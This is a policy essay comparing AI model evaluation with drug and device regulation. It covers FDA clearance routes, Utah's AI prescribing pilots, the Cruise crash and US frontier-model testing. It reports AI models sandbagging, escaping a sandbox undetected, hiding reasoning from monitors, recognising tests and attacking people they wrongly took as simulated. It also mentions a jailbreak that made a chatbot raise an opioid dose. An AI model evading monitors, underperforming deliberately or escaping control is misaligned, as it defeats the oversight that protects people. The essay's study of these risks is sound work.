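Anthropic's four cases also had a common cause. All of them came from tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

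Shared faults also change the pattern of harm after release. If harms were independent, a rate of one in a million would produce about 100 a day, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. With a shared fault, there might be none for months and then a huge number in one afternoon, because someone published a prompt that triggers the fault or hid one on a web page that agents read. Random sampling is unlikely to find such a prompt, so testers have to search for it as an attacker would. This kind of search can find faults but cannot measure how often they will occur.

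### What the model is able to do

A *capability evaluation* measures the most a model can do, for example in finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work. If a model can't do something dangerous even with expert help, there is less need to ask whether it would try. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

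Tests of whether a model can carry out an attack are better at showing danger than safety. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or left out a useful tool.

The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm is also becoming less useful as models improve. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, though not new ones. Once a model reaches this level of capability, its developer has to argue that safeguards make it safe enough to release.

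A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI found that models could do this when told to, but by December 2025 it had no evidence that they tried it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

The same month, AISI published an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities. One team trained some models to do this, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. The most promising method was to train the suspect models further on correct answers, which tended to bring the hidden ability back. A regulator could reasonably require this training before accepting that a model cannot do something. The training matters most for open-weight models, because their users can do it themselves.

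### What people can do with its help

An *uplift trial* measures how much better people do a task when they have an AI model. It is the closest AI equivalent of a controlled drug trial, because researchers can randomly choose which participants get the model.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the AI models of the time and half had only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group. This is only weakly reassuring, because so few people finished (about nine in total) that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible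 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Testing people's written plans is cheaper than testing their laboratory work. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the plans of those with only the internet. A plan's score is a surrogate endpoint, like tumour shrinkage in a cancer drug trial. It may predict success in the laboratory, but Hong's trial suggests that novices with AI help still find the practical work difficult.

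Trials can also measure how AI affects people's work. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks in early 2025 and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The main models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's follow-up, with newer tools, suggested that AI now saved time, although the results were also compatible with no effect. By then the comparison group was becoming unrepresentative, because many programmers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most.

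The programmers' mistake is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's recent exercise with Mythos 5.2, parts of which Mowshowitz quotes. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 on one involving rare-earth elements. Of these 32 people, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimates of time saved are also opinions, whereas a randomised comparison group would have provided evidence of what happens without the model.

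The randomised trials above mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. AI has improved a great deal since, so these trials cannot show that a model released in December 2026 adds little danger. A regulator could keep a group of volunteers and laboratories ready, so that a trial could begin as soon as a new model was available.

### What monitors catch

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions, and sometimes the reasoning it writes down as it works. The monitor can block an action or alert a person. Its records are evidence about real use, which tests before release can't provide. But according to AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

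*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are eroding, some faster than AISI expected. For example, models used to have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. GPT-6 Astra can now solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

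AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test shows what the model could do when told to escape, with its safeguards off, but gives little evidence of how often it would try in ordinary use.

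### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In December 2026 AISI reported that, in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure does not show how often the model was sure it was in a test, or whether it changed its behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the background.

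To interpret the figure, a regulator would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If that is also 96%, the suspicion does not help the model tell tests from real work. If it is 5%, the suspicion is about 19 times as common in tests, and a model that behaved well only when suspicious would look much safer than it was.

Anthropic has come closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects behaviour. In 43% of the records from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this does not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This gap matters in practice. Newer models behaved better than Mythos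 5 in repeats of AISI's hacking test, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models noticing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Researchers can try to find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test by suppressing the internal activity associated with that suspicion and repeating the test. When Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A regulator could require developers to report results with and without the suppression. Counting only the suspicions that a model writes down would not be enough, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always state them.

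A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test, which can be dangerous too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do just as much damage as one that disregards harm to them.

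### A safety case, worked through

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into one argument, so that a reviewer can see which claims the argument depends on. Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an agent that works inside an AI company and might steal the company's data. The version below follows their general approach but uses invented numbers.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
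|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches at least 99% of attempts | Testers make 300 attempts, and the monitor catches them all | The attempts may all use the same few tricks |
| The testers' attempts are at least as good as the agent's would be | Testers train a copy of the model to steal data | The model may still hide some of its ability |
| The monitor works as well in real use | Staff regularly plant fake attempts | An update may change the agent or its tools |
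| An alarm ends the danger | The agent loses its access automatically | Staff may restore access after too many false alarms |

The 99% comes from the 3/*n* rule, by which a monitor that catches all 300 attempts has a miss rate of at most about 1%. If all four claims hold, an agent that tries to steal data has at most a 1% chance of success, because its first attempt either gets past the monitor or ends its access.

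This limit applies no matter how likely the agent is to try. This is useful because nobody knows how to measure that likelihood, especially for a model that may recognise when it is being tested, but testers can measure how often the monitor catches an attempt.

It also doesn't account for many copies acting at once. If 1,000 copies of the agent tried at the same moment, about ten could succeed before anyone cut off their access. The company would have to limit the number of copies or make one alarm stop them all. If the monitor missed 45% of attempts, as AISI's did in its weakest sandbox, the first claim would fail and the company would need a stronger sandbox or a better monitor. A regulator reviewing a safety case should look for weaknesses like these, ideally with its own testers, because the developer has little reason to look hard for them.

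### Risks with no known probability

Of the three dangers people have in mind when they ask for an FDA for AI, unreliable products are the easiest to measure. For the program that summarises patient records, a regulator could require evidence that it leaves out an allergy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries. That takes 3,000 summaries without such an error, or about 4,700 if the testers find one. The developer should fix the number of summaries beforehand. Otherwise, it could keep testing until the result looked good.

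Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest a verdict of "pass" or "fail" when the whole range of plausible results is on one side of the limit, and "inconclusive" when it isn't. Under an approval regime, an inconclusive verdict would keep the product off the market, and a significant update would require a new test.

Tests can measure how much an AI model helps a hacker and how often its safeguards stop one, but not how many hackers there will be or whom they will target. A regulator could set limits on the parts of this risk that tests can measure. It could also require a staged release that gives access first to people who defend computer networks.

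There is no record of past cases from which to calculate the risk of an AI system speeding up the development of its successors or escaping human control. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst possible, but also against imposing the strictest possible rule because someone can imagine a terrible outcome. They argue that anyone imagining such outcomes should also consider how people would respond.

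Developers currently describe these risks in words rather than numbers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain. It was right to treat uncertainty as a reason for a higher rating, but an outsider cannot check a word like "low" against test results.

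A regulator could make such judgements easier to check without claiming to know the probability. It could require a safety case in which outsiders can test every claim, and limits on the agent's access that do not depend on its good behaviour. It could also require the developer to state in advance which findings would make it stop, such as an agent getting past its monitor or a model hiding an ability. If one of these occurred, the developer would have to pause until it could show what had gone wrong.

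## What has happened where AI already needs permission for a particular use?

American regulators already require permission for some uses of AI, including software that reads medical scans, AI that prescribes drugs in Utah and driverless taxis in California. Regulators in Utah and California have let companies reduce human supervision in steps. But regulators often accept much weaker evidence than a drug trial would provide, and those in California were slow to learn the worst fact about a serious crash because the company had not pointed it out.

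### Medical devices

In US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, as Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, who all work there, explain in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Class I includes simple products such as bandages, class II includes most scanners and imaging software, and class III includes pacemakers.

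A device's class largely determines how it reaches the market. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 authorised AI devices, and the table uses that count.

| Route | What the company must show | AI devices by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale | 1,553 |
| De Novo | A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective | 40 |
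| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | 21 |

Only about 1% of AI devices have gone through premarket approval, the closest of these routes to drug approval. About 96% were cleared because they resembled an earlier device, a route that doesn't usually require a new clinical trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the chain of clearances behind "predicate creep" can also pass on gaps in the evidence, because the earlier device may never have had a rigorous trial either.

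The "3" in that title is based on a strict standard of whether patients did better because their doctors used the device. Many more devices have had some test of accuracy. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices and found that about half had a reported clinical performance study, while a quarter were explicitly reported to have none. A program that measures the heart on a scan may not need a trial of whether it reduces deaths, but someone should at least check its measurements on real patients.

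Better-looking images can be less useful. Delfino and colleagues say that many imaging devices are cleared for very general purposes, on the basis of laboratory tests and sample images. They describe a study of AI that cleaned up CT scans taken with a reduced dose of radiation. Radiologists rated these images slightly higher than standard scans, at 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, but found only 136 of 161 liver tumours on them, compared with 159 on the standard scans. Image quality was therefore a misleading surrogate endpoint for tumour detection in this study. The lower radiation dose may explain some of the missed tumours, since the study changed the dose and the software together.

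### What the recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of recalls. According to MedTech Dive, it covered 950 devices and found that 60 of them, or 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Optometry Times (2025) reported that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Most of the recalled products had not been clinically validated.

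That suggests testing on patients would have caught some of the faults earlier. Two other analyses support this, but less firmly than they seem to. In *Generalizability*, only 13 of 43 recalled devices had reported a clinical performance study, a lower share than among devices as a whole. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Both papers count 43 recalls among 903 devices, so they probably analyze much the same data.

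Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company can often fix recalled software with an update, so a recalled device does not always leave the market. But a recall happens only if somebody notices the fault, and a radiologist who misses a tumour because the software smoothed it away may never find out.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. This seems a good idea because drug companies often start confirmatory studies years late. With an expiry date, a company whose study was late would lose its permission to sell.

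### Approving changes in advance

A company normally needs a new clearance for a significant change to its device. This is manageable for a hip implant but awkward for software that its maker wants to improve every month. The FDA therefore lets the company submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

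UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, has one of these plans. The patient's doctor sets the rules for adjusting insulin, and the app collects blood sugar readings and tells the patient how much to take. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that the company may, among other things:

- add languages and change the layout
- take readings from new glucose monitors
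- add newly approved insulins
- change the maximum dose that a doctor can set
- add features for calculating doses around meals

Every change must pass all the automated tests. Readings imported from another source must match manually entered ones exactly. The dosing must stay *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose, and the core clinical decisions must not change.

Some of these changes are trivial, but a higher maximum dose or a new way of dosing for meals could hurt someone if the company made a mistake. The public summary does not explain how the FDA decided that meal-related dosing falls outside the "core" decisions. A change beyond the plan can still require a new application. The FDA clearance letter gives a major change in intended use as an example.

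Plans like this work when the company can describe a change beforehand and there is a clear pass mark. UpDoc's engineers can test whether a new glucose monitor reports the right number. A plan for replacing a language model with its successor would be much harder to write, because nobody can list in advance what the new model will do differently.

### Has the FDA authorised any generative AI?

A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had yet to authorise a device that uses generative AI, which produces new text, images or speech. Mesko's count in September 2026 also found none. Yet McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced in June that it had clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models.

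The FDA's summary of the UpDoc device describes a "Conversation Service" that talks to the patient and a separate "Clinical Service", with insulin instructions computed from the doctor's settings, but it does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that a language model probably handles the conversation while fixed rules set the dose. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, was not certain that the announcement was about the device in the FDA's summary, which had been cleared the previous December.

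The FDA has cleared UpDoc, a device in which generative AI talks with patients, but it has probably not cleared any device in which generative AI makes the medical decision. Using AI only for conversation is still risky. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the fixed rules will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was similar to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. The application contained no clinical study of UpDoc, although the company did test whether patients and doctors could use it safely.

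Other generative AI reaches patients without authorisation. A pilot called TEMPO lets companies sell some digital health products while they collect data for a later application. One of these products is Limbic's Unpacked, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice, according to MedTech Dive and Innolitics. Ordinary chatbots that their makers do not present as medical products fall outside the FDA's remit, even when people use them for the same purposes as products that need authorisation. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health.

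In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, not official guidance, on how it might regulate generative AI devices. The proposed approach would grade each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the device would first take a broad set of automated tests. Depending on the risk, the company might then have to try it on past cases, run it silently alongside real doctors, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or carry out a prospective study. This is staged testing, with each step bringing the software closer to real patients. The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

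The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale tests one frozen version, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in cheaper clearances, but its point about testing a frozen version is a good one for software that changes often. However, monitoring catches a failure only after it has reached patients, and the record of late drug studies suggests that some companies would be slow to do it. Adding an expiry date would make the trade safer. By November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

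### Prescribing in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FDA in letting AI make a medical decision. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product if the company accepts certain conditions.

In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's AI could renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewing a prescription is easier than writing a new one because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The list left out opioids and ADHD medicines, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic had told the state that its AI agreed with doctors on treatment in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This was modest evidence for the pilot, because urgent care is a different job from renewing prescriptions and the agreement rate doesn't show who was right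 in the four cases where they disagreed.

The second pilot, by Nolla Health, began on 5 October and covers *new* prescriptions, according to a report that month in Becker's Hospital Review. The AI treats only acne and can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Supervision loosens as the number of prescriptions grows.

| Prescriptions | What the physician does | Rate of serious mistakes ruled out if there are none so far |
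|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves each one before the patient gets it | above 3 in 100 |
| 101–500 | Reviews each one afterwards | above 3 in 500 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the 3/*n* rule. Five hundred prescriptions without a mistake would be far too few for a drug like insulin, but may be enough for acne creams, where most mistakes mean a rash or a wasted month. The weekly sample is enough to notice if the AI suddenly gets much worse, but it could take months to detect a small decline. If 1% of prescriptions contain a mistake and the physician checks 20 a week, the physician would find a mistake in fewer than one week in five.

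A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also approve it too readily. The test would be better if, for some of the first 100 patients, the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's answer. The most useful result Utah could publish is how often physicians changed a prescription, and why.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned in response to the Doctronic pilot that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. Some evidence supports this concern. Mindgard, a security company, reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. OxyContin was not on the pilot's list of permitted drugs, so the AI could not have renewed it in the pilot. A short list limits the damage even if someone manipulates the model, but it doesn't help if a patient requesting a listed drug lies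 or forgets something important.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it with nobody at the wheel, and offering it for public use. A taxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. Companies must report collisions to the DMV within ten days.

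In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were obstructing fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

The worst crash happened on 2 October. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

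Cruise met DMV officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that employees had meant to show the whole video but that a poor internet connection may have hampered them. Nobody told the officials that the car had dragged her. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information.

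Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis that December.

The suspension came quickly, 22 days after the crash, whereas the diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale in America for more than two years after its withdrawal in Britain. California did not have to prove its case in court first, and Cruise's passengers could take another taxi, while some patients depend on a drug despite its serious risks. But the DMV relied on Cruise's own account of the crash. It would have been safer to require the company to send the complete recording automatically after any collision with a person.

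The state has since tightened the rules. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. The DMV's new regulations, first proposed in April 2025, also let it restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars may drive without having to suspend the whole permit. The regulations set a minimum of 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars at each stage. This minimum is low, because by the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles, more than ten times the rate for human drivers in cities.

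Companies have now driven far more than that. Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, with human driving in the same places. They reported in 2025 that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it must report serious crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data. Judging safety by deaths alone takes more miles. RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

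An average can also hide a fault that affects every car at once. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Many were sending requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

### What made the steps workable

The three cases have four useful features in common, although none of the cases has all four in full.

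| | Imaging software | Nolla's acne prescriptions | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A stated use, but often a very broad one | One condition and a short list of treatments | Approved areas and conditions |
| Countable outcomes | Missed tumours, if someone checks | Prescriptions that a physician would change | Crashes and injuries |
| Human fallback | A radiologist also reads the scan | A physician, whose role shrinks | A safety driver, then remote staff |
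| Permission that can be withdrawn | Recall or withdrawal | The state can end the pilot | Suspension or limits on the fleet |

The biggest difference is how easily people can count failures. A car crash is usually obvious to everyone nearby, and crash rates can be compared with decades of figures on human drivers. A tumour missed on a scan goes unnoticed unless somebody takes a second scan or the patient gets worse. That is probably why regulators know more about the safety of a few thousand driverless taxis than about most of the 1,614 medical devices, even though doctors have used some of them for many years.

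Human fallback protects the first users and produces evidence, because each correction by a physician or a safety driver is a recorded mistake. Both benefits shrink as the human steps back, so a regulator should decide beforehand what record would justify the next stage. Nolla's stages reportedly depend on the number of prescriptions. That number shows how much experience the AI has had, but the AI should advance only if the physicians have also found few enough mistakes.

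## How are the most capable AI models checked before release today?

China requires companies to pass tests before they offer a chatbot to the public, but most of the tests concern forbidden content. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of frontier models, but they do not need permission to release one. In the United States, developers voluntarily let the government test their models. In June 2026, however, the government used export controls to force one model off the market.

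### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US government's main office for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It cannot require a test or block a release, so it relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

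By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. CAISI can also test in classified settings. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, quotes a former OpenAI safety researcher who says only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

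The White House had the announcement of the May agreements deleted within days. Gold's sources said it would have conflicted with an executive order President Trump planned to sign.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. It gave access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. This was a staged release, but Anthropic alone chose the users and decided when to begin the next stage. In June it widened access with two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public version with more safeguards.

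Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design the following voluntary process within 60 days:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) measures a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
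- The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The benchmark threshold determines which models the government examines, but the order doesn't specify what a model must do to pass or what happens if it does badly. The process also covers only hacking, so it would not address a model that could help make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that dangerous models could go undetected if their developers decline to take part or if the review is too short.

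The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Companies face no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that those that do may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

### How Fable came off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The suspension included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that cutting off only foreign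 nationals was too complex, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish its letter (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). The concern was that users might be able to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and other outside groups had tested the model before launch, and that none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall, and that applying such a standard to every company could stop new frontier models altogether (Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*).

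The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access began to return the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, but it was unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). "Approve" is a term used in licensing, although the June order said it was not creating a licensing system.

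There was no legal contradiction, because the denial applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, which include export controls.

They were a poor fit for the problem, though. If people could jailbreak Fable, an American criminal could do it as easily as a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners. It stopped everyone only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. As with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, officials believed a product was dangerous but had no law that dealt directly with the danger, so they used another law that was available.

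At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. Gold reports that the company complained that this approach was unsustainable and later released the model widely.

### Who made the decision?

CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before it went offline, but the findings had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Commerce Department formally issued the order, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a contest among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, his former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

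Amazon, which has its own AI business, was one of those with access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon may have been right, and a regulator should listen to anyone who finds a flaw. But when a rival drug company complains to the FDA, the agency's own reviewers examine the evidence. The Cato Institute says that in this case the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

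CAISI's position was already weak. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead it. The department replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still settling in (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer reported that people attributed the change partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall resigned after a few months.

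In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while the administration put the new order into effect. The reports had been useful. One, published in September 2025, found that attackers could take control of agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek much more easily than agents built on American models.

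The pause was still in place in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. By then the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It still had no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the arrangement.

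Both sides may be right. In June, CAISI was independent enough to test Fable on technical grounds, but no one had to act on its findings. Closer ties to the White House might make officials take its findings seriously, but outsiders would have less reason to believe them, especially if they aren't published.

The centre is also small, with about 30 staff and a regular budget of $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on AISI. A loan raises this year's total to about $15 million. Transformer notes that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but mention none found by CAISI. That may reflect what CAISI is allowed to disclose as well as what it found.

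### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gold reports that even AI companies were unsure which models it covered.

The day before, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, had asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but argued that the government must disclose its standards and procedures. They added that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress, which was writing laws on the same subject, also needed to see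 it.

The administration has given reasons for moving quickly and keeping the rules loose. In the order, it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promises to rapidly deploy the best technology against threats. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds the aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI. Defenders of the approach told Gold that detailed rules could soon be out of date. This is a serious argument, given how quickly the computing power threshold in *Certified Safe* became outdated.

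The order requires confidentiality for developers' intellectual property and classifies the benchmark, but gives no reason for classifying it. There are good reasons to do so, since developers who knew the questions could train their models on them, and the results could show criminals which model to use.

But those reasons for secrecy apply only to the test questions and some of the results. A testing framework could still publish its rules on which models it covers, how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can object, just as examination boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark without publishing next year's questions.

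### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

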